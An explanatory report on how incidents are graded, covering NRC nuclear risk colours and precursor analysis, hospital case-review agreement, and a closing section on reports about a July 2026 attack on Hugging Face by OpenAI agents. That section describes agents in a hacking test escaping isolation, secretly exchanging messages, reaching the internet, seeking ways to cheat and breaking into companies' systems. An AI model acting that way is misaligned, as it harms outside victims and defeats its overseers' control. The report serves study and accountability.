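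When a technician closes the wrong valve, the company writes the report rather than the technician. The company therefore decides how to describe the technician's mistake and any mistake by the managers who wrote the procedure.

A company can also withdraw a report. In November 2023, staff at the Dresden plant found air in a pipe of an emergency cooling system and declared the system out of order for 38 minutes. A contractor later concluded that the system would have worked anyway, and the company withdrew its report. The NRC's analysts still assessed the event and agreed that the system had not lost its safety function. The UK Airprox Board, by contrast, stops work when a pilot withdraws a case.

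### How the NRC calculates the risk

Core damage means that a reactor's fuel overheats enough to be seriously damaged, as happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Core damage frequency is the number of such accidents that engineers expect per year at one reactor. Core damage probability is the chance of such an accident during a particular period or event.

The NRC estimates these numbers with a computer model of each plant. Such a model contains a great many chains of failures, but one chain is enough to show the method. Suppose that an invented plant loses its outside electricity once in 25 years on average. It has two emergency diesel generators, and each fails to work one time in 20. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the reactor, but it fails one time in 10. The crew then has a few hours to restore power, and fails one time in 5. If these failures are independent,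 the core damage frequency from this chain is:

0.04 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.000002 a year

During a test, workers discover that one generator has been broken for 73 days because of a bad maintenance procedure. With that generator certain to fail, the frequency is:

0.04 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00004 a year

The fault lasted a fifth of a year, so it added this much risk:

(0.00004 − 0.000002) × 73/365 = 0.0000076

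That is about 1 in 130,000. To find the colour, the NRC compares the result with the thresholds in NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026).

| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | Above that, up to 1 in 100,000 | Low |
| Yellow | Above that, up to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High |

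The broken generator is White. It would have become Yellow if nobody had found the fault for another 24 days, even though the bad procedure would have been the same. The NRC has a second set of thresholds, ten times stricter, for faults that make a large and early release of radioactivity more likely. In areas such as security, where a core damage calculation may make no sense, it uses other criteria.

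For a fault like this one, the precursor program uses the same kind of calculation and often accepts the result from the first process. Its threshold for calling the fault a precursor is 1 in 1,000,000, so the broken generator qualifies.

The two methods give very different answers if a storm cuts off the plant's outside electricity during those 73 days. Suppose that the second generator starts and nothing worse happens. The precursor analysts take the storm and the broken generator as facts, but still count the chance that the second generator could have failed:

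0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001

The plant had a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, about 130 times the first figure. The colour stays White as long as the company did not cause the power cut. The NRC (2000) explained in an early edition of its manual that the colour reflects the added risk from all the accidents that might have begun while the equipment was faulty, whereas an event's risk is the chance of damage when the event happened.

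Counting the generator's possible failure guards against outcome bias, since a lucky escape doesn't lower the estimate. But the estimate is only as accurate as the failure rates in the model. If one batch of bad fuel could stop both generators, a calculation that treated their failures as independent would make the plant look safer than it was.

### Events with a number and no colour

The NRC gives a colour only if a failing by the company caused the problem. A broken pump does not count as a failing, but poor maintenance instructions that caused it to break do. The NRC therefore has to decide whether the company's conduct was at fault before it grades severity.

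An emergency diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, and the NRC provisionally graded the matter worse than Green for both reactors. After reviewing the company's own evaluation, the NRC decided that no failing by the company had caused the breakdown, and it dropped the colour grade. It recorded only a minor violation in the maintenance instructions, which it could not directly link to the failure. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) still reports that the failure increased the probability of core damage by 1 in 100,000 for one reactor and 1 in 200,000 for the other.

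Someone deciding whether to penalise the company would want the first result, because a company shouldn't be punished for a breakdown it didn't cause. An engineer at another plant with the same generator would want the second. A problem can also receive a finding without being counted as a precursor. In 2024 the NRC gave the Millstone plant a White finding for a security problem, but the precursor analysts left it out because it had not increased the risk of core damage.

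Most reports never reach a detailed calculation. Hunter counts 165 event reports in 2024, of which the analysts dismissed 141 in an initial screening. Eight of that year's ten precursors came from failings graded worse than Green, and the analysts found the other two themselves. Over the decade from 2015, only about half of precursors came from such failings, so a reader who looked only at the colour grades would miss many of the riskiest events.

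The risk threshold for calling an event a "precursor" varies by plant. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire also damaged a second transformer, which left half of the safety equipment running on a diesel generator. The analysts estimated the probability of core damage at 6 in a million. Four months later, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside electricity, and they estimated 4 in a million. Only the South Texas event counts as a precursor. For events of this kind, the threshold is the higher of 1 in a million and the plant's own estimated risk from losing its normal cooling water supply and steam condenser. At Waterford that risk was 18 in a million.

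A common threshold would make the count easier to interpret, but the count would still be a poor measure of total risk, because a few events account for most of it. Two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, both losses of outside electricity, accounted for about 65 per cent of the combined risk.

### Davis-Besse and the false assurances

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the fuel. Some of the reactor's cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through a cracked tube in the lid, and the acid had eaten away the thick structural steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have needed its emergency cooling systems to prevent core damage.

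The NRC had asked about cracks like this the year before, after other plants found them. It wanted the plants most at risk to inspect their lids by the end of 2001. Davis-Besse's operator asked for more time and described its past inspections as more thorough than they had been. Boric acid deposits had kept its staff from seeing part of the lid. The NRC compromised and let the plant run until February 2002.

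The NRC gave the operator's failure to prevent the corrosion a Red finding, the most serious grade. The precursor analysts also ranked the damage among the worst cases they had assessed, although nobody had been hurt and the core was intact.

Neither grade measured the operator's honesty, because a hole of that size is equally dangerous whether or not the company described its inspections truthfully. The operator later paid penalties, and in an agreement with federal prosecutors it accepted responsibility for false information that employees had given the NRC.

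The regulator made its most important decision, to let the plant keep running, before anyone had written an event report. It had no independent record of the lid's condition and relied on the company's description, although it could have sent someone to look.

### How a company contests a colour

An inspector usually makes the first estimate. If the failing may be worse than Green, a panel of NRC managers reviews the case and issues a preliminary colour. The company can answer in writing or argue its case at a public meeting called a Regulatory Conference. The NRC then reconsiders, and aims to issue a final colour within 255 days of identifying the problem. The company can appeal against a final White, Yellow or Red, though the NRC (2024) warns its staff against letting appeals turn into long, expensive reviews.

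A wartime submarine captain had no comparable chance to answer his endorsements. Letting the company respond is useful because it knows its equipment better than the regulator does and may have test results that the inspector hasn't seen. The NRC dropped Sequoyah's colour after reviewing the company's evidence. But a company has no reason to volunteer evidence that a grade is too low. Only the company can use this appeal process, though an NRC employee who thinks an initial screening is wrong can ask for a review board.

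Companies contest colours because worse grades bring extra inspections. The NRC combines the colours with data on each plant's performance in a table called the Action Matrix. Until 2026, a plant with one or two White results in the same area of performance went into the second column. Three Whites or one Yellow put it in the third, for degraded performance, and several Yellows or one Red put it in the fourth. NRC inspectors spend more time at a plant as it moves to a higher column.

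Davies (2026), in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*, reports that only five of 95 US reactors were in the second of the NRC's five performance categories for 2025, including both reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee.

### The industry's confidential ratings

After Three Mile Island, the companies that ran America's reactors set up their own watchdog, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include people from other plants, visit each plant and judge how well its staff operate it. INPO gives the plant's managers a rating from 1 (best) to 5, but does not publish the ratings or the reports behind them.

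The NRC lists its precursors in a searchable public database, which its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes. Anyone can see that the Waterford fire had a higher estimated risk than the South Texas power cut and ask why only one was a precursor. Public reports also let engineers at rival companies learn from a fault, and let people who live near a plant judge whether the regulator is too lenient.

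The best argument for INPO's secrecy is that it lets the visiting evaluators be blunt. A manager can show them a badly run control room without worrying about newspapers or lawsuits, and they can criticise habits that break no regulation. Companies pay for INPO, which gives it a reason to be lenient. But the companies also have a reason to want it to be strict, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all the others. Outsiders can't tell which reason is stronger without seeing the ratings.

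Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need to separate learning from accountability. The nuclear industry roughly does this, with INPO giving frank advice and the NRC providing public accountability. The two organisations have a written agreement. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), a record of the commissioners' decisions, directs NRC staff to consider updating that agreement after an assessment due in December 2028.

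The NRC keeps some things private too. It withholds two parts of its grading method for security, for example.

### What the NRC changed in 2025 and 2026

Congress told the NRC in 2024 to find ways to make its oversight more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on the plants. The changes that followed affect what a grade triggers, which small failings are graded, and how often inspectors look for them.

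Under the first change, the NRC no longer counts a White failing in the Action Matrix if the company identified the failing itself, though the NRC still grades it White and inspects the repair. Gavrilas (2025), then the NRC's most senior staff manager, argues in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* that this will encourage companies to find and fix faults before an emergency exposes them. The commissioners approved the change in January 2026 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

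This fits Levitt and Snyder's model. It is better than giving the failing a lighter colour, because other plants still learn how serious it was. But companies and inspectors may now argue about who found the fault. Gavrilas estimates that companies themselves had found about 20 per cent of the previous decade's White failings, but she calls the figure approximate because old inspection reports are often unclear about who found the fault. The commissioners told the staff to define this clearly.

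In the same decision, the commissioners ended the rule that several White results together could move a plant to the third column. Gavrilas notes that no plant had moved there that way since 2015. The old rule therefore looks unnecessary, but it may have led companies with two Whites to take extra care to avoid another. Three low-risk failings in one area can also share a cause, such as poor training, that can't be seen from any one of them. According to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026), three of the five commissioners approved the package only in part. The NRC issued its revised rules for the Action Matrix in May 2026.

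The commissioners also replaced the 23 detailed labels that inspectors used for the causes of a failing with three broad areas. Inspectors should agree more often with fewer choices, but plant staff will learn less from the label about what to fix.

#### The line between minor and Green

An inspector who finds a small failing must first decide whether it is too minor to grade. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026) shows that NRC regions used to differ widely in how many Green findings they recorded, with the largest gap in 2013. Guidance and training in 2015 brought the regions closer. But the effect fades as trained inspectors leave, and the inconsistency was still a concern in surveys and evaluations up to 2023.

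A difference in counts does not prove that the inspectors disagreed, because plants in one region could have been worse run than those in another.

The NRC has rewritten the screening questions. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's guide for plant operators, explains that inspectors now apply numerical thresholds and fixed questions early in the screening, which should leave less to personal judgement. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* predicts that inspectors will document fewer findings of very low significance, although companies must still correct every violation. The thresholds above Green have not changed.

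At least one member of the NRC's staff formally objected to the new screening method. King's paper mentions the objection, but the NRC has not published it or the manager's response.

#### Fewer inspections

In March 2026 the commissioners approved the largest cut to routine inspections since the current system began in 2000. Together with other recent and proposed changes, it reduces inspection hours by 38 per cent. A typical two-reactor site needed 2,012 hours a year before the cut, so it would now need roughly 1,250. Each site keeps at least two resident inspectors, who work there permanently.

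King argues that the plants have become safer. Precursors fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years, and since 2020 reactors have shut down suddenly about half as often as in the early 2000s. The NRC recorded about 70 per cent fewer failings graded worse than Green per year from 2015 to 2024 than from 2000 to 2014.

The sudden shutdowns are the strongest evidence because they are easy to count and happen whether or not an inspector is present. The failings are weaker evidence because inspectors find some of them only by looking. In Gavrilas's review of 84 failings worse than Green, 35 per cent came from NRC inspections of security, emergency planning and radiation safety.

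Most of the improvement in precursors also seems to have come before the last decade. Hunter found no significant trend in their overall rate between 2015 and 2024. Failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, matching the program's worst three-year total. This doesn't show that the plants are becoming more dangerous, and Hunter thinks current oversight is working. But that oversight included the inspections the NRC is now cutting, and King acknowledges that nobody can calculate exactly how many inspection hours a plant needs.

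The commissioners have ordered a review of the combined effects and allowed the staff to restore inspections if safety declines significantly. With fewer inspectors visiting, the NRC will depend more on the companies' own event reports to notice a decline.

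## Hospital case reviews and how far reviewers agree

The NRC's regional counts could not show whether its inspectors graded differently or the plants themselves differed. Medical researchers can separate the two, because several doctors can independently grade the same patient's notes. Decades of such tests give reason to doubt a grade from a single reviewer.

### The National Confidential Enquiry

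In British medicine, the closest thing to a paired report comes from the National Confidential Enquiry into Patient Outcome and Death (NCEPOD), an independent charity backed by the medical royal colleges. It began in the 1980s by studying deaths after surgery, and now studies one illness or group of patients at a time.

*Learning Together* (Tavaré, McWilliams and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of adults with a learning disability, meaning an impairment of both intellectual and social functioning that began before adulthood. Hospitals identified 12,883 of these adults who had come in as emergencies between July and September 2024. NCEPOD picked up to six at random from each hospital. It sent a questionnaire to the consultant (senior specialist) in charge of each patient's care and asked the hospital for a copy of the patient's notes.

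NCEPOD then recruited doctors, specialist nurses and other health professionals to read the notes and questionnaires. At least one reviewer graded each case. The reviewers worked in meetings, where they stopped at intervals to summarise their cases and ask colleagues from other specialties for an opinion.

NCEPOD uses the same grades in all its studies. In this one, the reviewers gave them to 366 patients' care.

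| Grade | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good practice | 134 | 36.6% |
| Room for improvement in clinical care | 71 | 19.4% |
| Room for improvement in organisational care | 81 | 22.1% |
| Room for improvement in both | 67 | 18.3% |
| Less than satisfactory | 13 | 3.6% |

There is also a grade for notes with too little information to judge. The others are conduct grades, but they cover the hospital's organisation as well as its staff, so a reviewer can mark a case down because the hospital lacked a specialist nurse, and not blame the doctor.

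NCEPOD defines good practice as a standard "you would accept from yourself, your trainees and your institution". The definition is easy to understand, but it depends on the reviewer's own standards, so a strict surgeon and a tolerant one can both follow it exactly and still grade the same case differently.

The reviewers do not know whose work they are grading. According to NCEPOD's *Quality & validation*, which describes its methods in an earlier study, staff removed anything that could identify a patient, hospital or clinician before any clinician saw the papers. NCEPOD's *Quality and confidentiality* describes how staff contacted the hospital or clinician about missing answers before replacing the case number with one that had no link to the hospital. This avoids part of the problem that Barach and Small saw in anonymous reports, because staff can question the author before the name is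 removed, but a reviewer who later notices a contradiction probably has nobody to ask.

The published report contains totals and anonymised examples, and it covers too few patients from each hospital to rank hospitals. Consultants therefore have little to fear from answering frankly, but they also can't look up how the reviewers graded their own patients.

The sample was smaller than planned. NCEPOD selected 1,040 patients but ended up with 666 questionnaires and only 366 sets of notes. If badly organised hospitals were slower to send their notes, the grades would make care look better than it was.

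### The consultant's view and the reviewer's

The study asked the consultants and the reviewers some of the same questions, including whether the patient's treatment had differed from what a similar person without a learning disability would have received. The consultants thought it had differed for 38 of 626 patients (6.1 per cent), while the reviewers thought so for 91 of 342 (26.6 per cent).

The consultants and the reviewers also disagreed about assessments of mental capacity, which establish whether a patient can understand enough to decide about treatment. The consultants thought the assessments could have been better in 21 per cent of cases, and the reviewers in 57 per cent.

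The two groups of patients were not identical, so some of the gap could come from which patients' notes arrived. That is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the reviewers found more than twice as many cases of different treatment among roughly half as many patients.

Some of the consultants may have been defending themselves, but they had also met the patients and knew things that nobody had written down. When a reviewer finds no capacity assessment in the notes, either nobody did one or nobody recorded it. The staff whose care is under review also wrote most of the notes, so the notes are not a fully independent record.

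The reviewers' opinions about good care may also have influenced some of the study's findings. They graded care as good for 49 per cent of patients whose carers took part throughout the stay and 26 per cent of those whose carers did not. Carers may well improve care by explaining what a patient needs. But the same gap would appear, even if the treatment were no different, if reviewers gave higher grades because they consider it good practice to involve carers.

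Self-grading does more damage when the grade determines whether anyone else will review the incident. *Ombudsman launches investigation into duty of candour* (Public Service Ombudsman, 2026) describes an incident in which a patient could have died. The hospital trust classed it as "low harm", so it didn't have to tell the regulator, the Care Quality Commission. The trust told the regulator only after the ombudsman, which handles complaints about public services, intervened.

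### Structured judgement review

NCEPOD studies a sample of patients nationwide. A hospital that wants to examine deaths among its own patients can use structured judgement review, in which a clinician reads a dead patient's notes and assesses each phase of care. Patient Safety Learning's *Using the structured judgement review method* (2016) lists the phases: the first 24 hours, ongoing care, care during a procedure, care around an operation, and end-of-life care. The reviewer writes an explicit judgement and gives a score for each phase, then does the same for the patient's care overall.

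The written judgements let readers see why a patient's care scored badly and disagree with the reasoning, as they could with Morton's endorsements. Separate scores also keep an excellent operation from hiding two days of neglect on the ward afterwards.

In this kind of review, the account is usually the notes that staff made while treating the patient, rather than a new statement from the treating doctor. Staff wrote them before they knew how the case would end, which protects the notes from hindsight. But a busy doctor writes notes for the next shift and may leave out reasoning that a reviewer needs.

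The Royal College of Physicians' *Guidance for healthcare organisations* (2024) describes a version for hospitals that want outside reviewers. The reviewers grade the treatment plan, communication with colleagues, dealings with the family, and record keeping, each from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), with 3 as adequate. They then give the whole case one of NCEPOD's grades. The record-keeping grade is the closest to an accuracy grade, but it measures how full and usable the notes are, not whether they are correct.

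The hospital commissions the review and pays at least £11,000 for a single case, plus £500 a day for each reviewer. For a larger review, the College suggests sending ten randomly selected cases as well as five that have caused concern. The random cases show reviewers the hospital's ordinary care, so they are less likely to mistake a common weakness for one doctor's failing.

Some reviewers also grade whether the death was avoidable. They grade this separately from the quality of care, since a patient may receive poor care and die of something nobody could have treated. *Consequences of the emergency response to COVID-19* reproduces the College's six-point avoidability scale, on which 1 means definitely avoidable and 6 definitely not. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, a large English study, classed deaths graded 4 to 6 as avoidable. Because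 the two scales run in opposite directions, combining their scores without converting them would count the wrong deaths as avoidable.

Under Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust's *Mortality Structured Judgement Review Tool*, a case needs no further action if it scores 3 ("adequate") or more overall and the reviewer found no problem that probably or definitely led to harm. One reviewer's choice between "poor" and "adequate" can therefore decide whether other doctors discuss a death. An after-action review avoids disagreement over grades because it doesn't give one, but a hospital with hundreds of deaths a year needs some way to choose which ones to discuss.

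### Identical care, different outcomes

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to participants and told them how each had turned out. They made clear that participants had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the outcome should not have affected how participants judged the thinking behind the decision. Participants still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good.

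Three researchers then tested anaesthetists, using the American Society of Anesthesiologists' collection of malpractice claims. Reviewers for the collection judged whether care had been substandard, and the researchers wanted to know whether this process was biased, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's report *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

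Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had injured a patient. For each case, they wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the cases at random into two sets and asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge whether the care was appropriate.

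The severity of the injury significantly changed the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. All 112 reviewers were specialists who gave anaesthetics themselves, so the bias can't have come from ignorance of the work.

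Newer experiments have found similar effects in other kinds of doctor. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, emergency doctors and general practitioners read four short cases. In three of them, more doctors called the care inadequate when the patient did badly, and they judged in retrospect that the bad outcome had been more likely. The exception was a case of headache, where the bad outcome was rare enough that the doctors recognised it as bad luck. The researchers also suspect that outcome bias is weaker when the care was excellent, because there is less to reinterpret once the outcome is known.

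If a patient dies after what looks like a routine operation, the surgeon may have done something that the notes don't mention, so a grader may reasonably read them again. But this possibility doesn't justify the anaesthetists' ratings, because the two versions of each case contained the same facts about the care. Nor does it justify excusing poor care when the patient recovers.

### What kappa measures

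Even without this bias, reviewers often disagree. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which they give the same answer, but two reviewers who mostly say "no" will often agree by chance.

Suppose that two reviewers read the notes of the same 100 patients who died, and each decides whether the death was preventable.

| | B: preventable | B: not preventable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
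| A: preventable | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: not preventable | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree in 80 cases. But each reviewer calls 20 per cent of deaths preventable, and if they had handed out those verdicts at random, they would still have agreed quite often:

(0.2 × 0.2) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68

Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

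κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from about 0.2 to 0.4 are called "fair" and those from 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate". A kappa of 0.38 sounds much worse than 80 per cent agreement, although both describe the same table.

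The hospital cares most about the deaths that somebody thought were preventable. Between them the reviewers flagged 30 patients, and they agreed on only 10. When one reviewer says "preventable", there is an even chance that the other says so too:

(2 × 10) / (20 + 20) = 50%

The equivalent figure for "not preventable" is 87.5 per cent. Researchers call these positive and negative agreement. A Dutch national review, *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients*, had second reviewers read about a tenth of its records without knowing the first verdict and judge whether the patient had suffered an adverse event, meaning an unintended injury caused by care. Positive agreement was 63 per cent and negative agreement 75 per cent.

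Kappa is hard to compare between studies because it depends on how common each verdict is. If the two reviewers had agreed on 40 preventable deaths and 40 unpreventable ones, raw agreement would still be 80 per cent, but chance agreement would fall to 50 per cent and kappa would rise to 0.6.

Agreement better than chance is also a low standard. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists judged 48 mishap reports and agreed more than chance would predict on whether the care was appropriate and whether someone had made an error. More experienced anaesthetists did not agree noticeably better than others. The invented reviewers above also agree more than chance would predict, yet they disagree about two-thirds of the patients that either of them flagged.

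Reviewers can also agree closely and still be wrong. If they all grade care lower because the patient died, they will agree with one another, much as the staff of Bomber Command's Wellington group agreed with its crews.

### Was the death preventable?

Reviewers agree more easily on whether care injured a patient than on whether better care would have prevented the injury. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee judged the same deaths twice. Its verdicts were reliable on whether an adverse event had happened but only fairly reliable on whether it was preventable. The committee also named the cause of each preventable event. It judged only nine cases preventable in both rounds, and kappa for their causes was 0.5, with a margin of error from 0 to 1, which is too wide to support any conclusion about agreement on causes.

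Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, analysed many more judgements, drawn from two collections of notes that several doctors had read independently. The British patients were over 65 and had been admitted with breathing problems. The Americans had died in seven veterans' hospitals in the 1990s, and the sample deliberately included extra cases in which something might have gone wrong. Earlier reviewers had removed patients who were receiving only comfort care.

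| | British notes | American notes |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 191 | 111 |
| Reviewers | 22 | 13 |
| Reviews | 653 | 383 |
| Ratings of "probably" or "definitely" preventable | 9% | 9% |
| Reliability of one review | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Reliability here is the share of the variation in ratings that came from real differences between the deaths. In the British sample it was 27 per cent. Another 14 per cent of the variation came from some reviewers being generally stricter than others. The remaining 58 per cent came from reviewers being harsher than usual about some patients and milder about others, in ways that other reviewers did not share.

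A hospital could correct for strict reviewers, as an examination board does with strict markers. But most of the disagreement comes from reviewers seeing particular cases differently, which a hospital can't correct in this way because nobody knows in advance which cases those will be. Te (2022), in a thesis on case reviews, also describes substantial disagreement about the overall quality of care and says its sources are unknown.

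Inconsistent ratings exaggerate the number of extreme cases. Some deaths are rated "probably preventable" only because a reviewer was unusually harsh. In a study by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues, 9 per cent of ratings were "probably preventable" or "definitely preventable". When they estimated the average rating reviewers would give each death, less than 1 per cent of deaths fell into those categories.

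In 2001, Hayward and Hofer had already reached a similar conclusion from the American reviews. Taken at face value, the ratings implied that with the best possible care, about 6 per cent of the patients would have left hospital alive. After allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency and for how ill the patients were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that 0.5 per cent would have lived another three months in good mental health.

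These figures do not mean that poor care kills hardly anyone. The reviewers also estimated the chance that better care would have saved each patient, and in Britain the average was 17.5 per cent. If those estimates were right, better care would have saved about 33 people:

191 × 0.175 ≈ 33

Counting only deaths that had a better than even chance of being prevented gives a total of one or none, because it leaves out every patient who lost a 20 or 30 per cent chance of survival. But Manaseki-Holland and colleagues warn that there is little evidence that the reviewers' percentages match real probabilities. They would use the ratings only to rank cases from worst care to best.

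### Hiding the outcome

A reviewer who doesn't know the outcome can't be biased by it. The *HiSLAC case record review data collection form*, from a study of specialist care in English hospitals, lists the facts that the project team kept from its reviewers, including whether the patient died.

Hiding the outcome from the grader takes little effort, and Caplan and colleagues' experiment gives a good reason to do it. But it is harder with full notes, because the last pages usually show whether the patient went home. Someone would have to cut the notes off at the decision under review, and that person would be choosing what the grader sees.

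The outcome can't be hidden in structured judgement reviews of deaths, because reviewers know that every patient died. This knowledge can't make one case look worse than another, but it may make all the care look worse than it was. A hospital could address this by mixing in the notes of similar patients who survived. Hiding the outcome could reduce agreement, because reviewers would lose a cue that had pushed them all in the same direction, but the grades would still be fairer.

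### Adding reviewers

Averaging several independent ratings helps because their inconsistencies partly cancel out. If one review has reliability r, the usual formula for the average of n reviews is:

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With the British figure of 0.27 for a single reviewer, reliability rises to 0.43 with two reviewers and 0.60 with four. It takes eleven to reach 0.8, which many researchers would want before judging an individual case. Few hospitals could spare eleven doctors for each death, but two or three are realistic and would help most with cases near a threshold for further action.

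In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, four doctors rated each of 480 deaths. The reliability of a single rating was 0.14, and the researchers report 0.68 for the average of all four. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to 0.14 gives only 0.39 for four ratings, so the two figures probably come from different calculations. Averaging raised reliability either way, but it is unclear by how much.

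The same study shows how easily a single reviewer could miss a case. A statistical model sorted 8.4 per cent of the deaths into a "possibly preventable" group, yet half of the individual ratings for those patients put the chance of prevention at 25 per cent or less.

### Discussing the case before grading it

The Royal College of Physicians tries to have at least two reviewers grade each case separately. They then go through the care one phase at a time with a chairperson and agree on the grades. The College calls this a "confirm and challenge" discussion.

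A discussion can correct plain mistakes, such as a reviewer overlooking a blood test on page 90. It also guarantees that the two reviewers agree, since they leave with one set of grades, but another pair might have chosen different ones. In a 2000 study by Hofer and colleagues, doctors who had discussed a case agreed more closely with each other afterwards, but no more closely with doctors outside the discussion, possibly because one doctor had simply persuaded the other.

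Agreement reached through discussion is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a hospital records only the agreed grade, the record won't show that its reviewers' original grades were two steps apart. The hospital could keep both original grades, or occasionally give the same notes to a second panel, as the hospital committee did when it judged its own cases again.

Which cases reviewers discuss also matters. In the English study of avoidable deaths, the reviewers were 67 experienced doctors who had a day's training, written guidance and an expert to consult. They had to discuss any death they considered at all avoidable with the expert, which guarded against false alarms. But if a reviewer wrongly judged a death unavoidable, the rule didn't require them to discuss it with anyone.

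Reviewers can agree well in favourable conditions. Researchers who used structured judgement review on 300 deaths after intensive care in three English hospitals reported a weighted kappa of 0.77 (a measure of agreement that gives partial credit when grades are close). They were trained researchers working on one project, and their conditions may differ from those of consultants on a rota who fit reviews around their clinics.

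### Writing down the criteria

Explicit criteria replace a reviewer's general impression with set questions. *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* compared three ways of deciding whether a medicine's harmful effect was preventable. One relied on best practice, another on whether someone had made an error, and the third on an algorithm. Clinicians agreed with each other about equally well using all three, with kappas between 0.53 and 0.55.

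The choice of method made little difference because the three nearly always gave the same answer. Agreement was much lower, between 0.30 and 0.40, when clinicians had to separate "definitely" from "probably" preventable events. Reviewers may not be able to tell the steps of a finer scale apart, so adding steps may not make their grades more precise.

The study didn't include clinicians who worked without any criteria, so it can't show whether criteria are better than none. Criteria probably help most with questions reviewers can answer from the notes. In the learning disability study, the reviewers found 50 patients whose observations on arrival were incomplete, and 43 of them had no pain score. Another reader could check that count quickly. But complete and timely observations don't show that the hospital made the right diagnosis.

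## The reports on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Hospital reviewers can grade only the notes that a hospital sends them. Three researchers had the same problem in the summer of 2026, when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI systems. For the first two weeks, they had records of only about 30 per cent of what those systems had done in the attack.

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that plan and act on their own, sometimes for days. Each agent's task, taken from a test called ExploitGym, was to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a secret string of characters as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but many of them found a way to exchange messages, reached the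 internet and looked for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### Who wrote the reports and on what terms

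Hugging Face, the victim, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) while it was still working out whether the attacker had reached customers' data. It followed this with a detailed timeline on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions by the attacker, which Hugging Face recovered from sources that included the agents' own logs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that staff had difficulty reading the logs with commercial AI models, because the models' safeguards could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face therefore used a freely available Chinese model on its own computers.

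Hugging Face could see what the agents had done to its systems but had no record of the instructions they had received or of what had happened inside OpenAI. On 28 July, Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that OpenAI had not yet explained in detail how its agents had got out.

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August fills in much of this. OpenAI spent about five weeks on it and had access to all its own records, including those from the models' training. It hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its key findings, but the report doesn't list which findings CrowdStrike checked.

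The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

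They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' misbehaviour during training in May and most of their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which went on until 19 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

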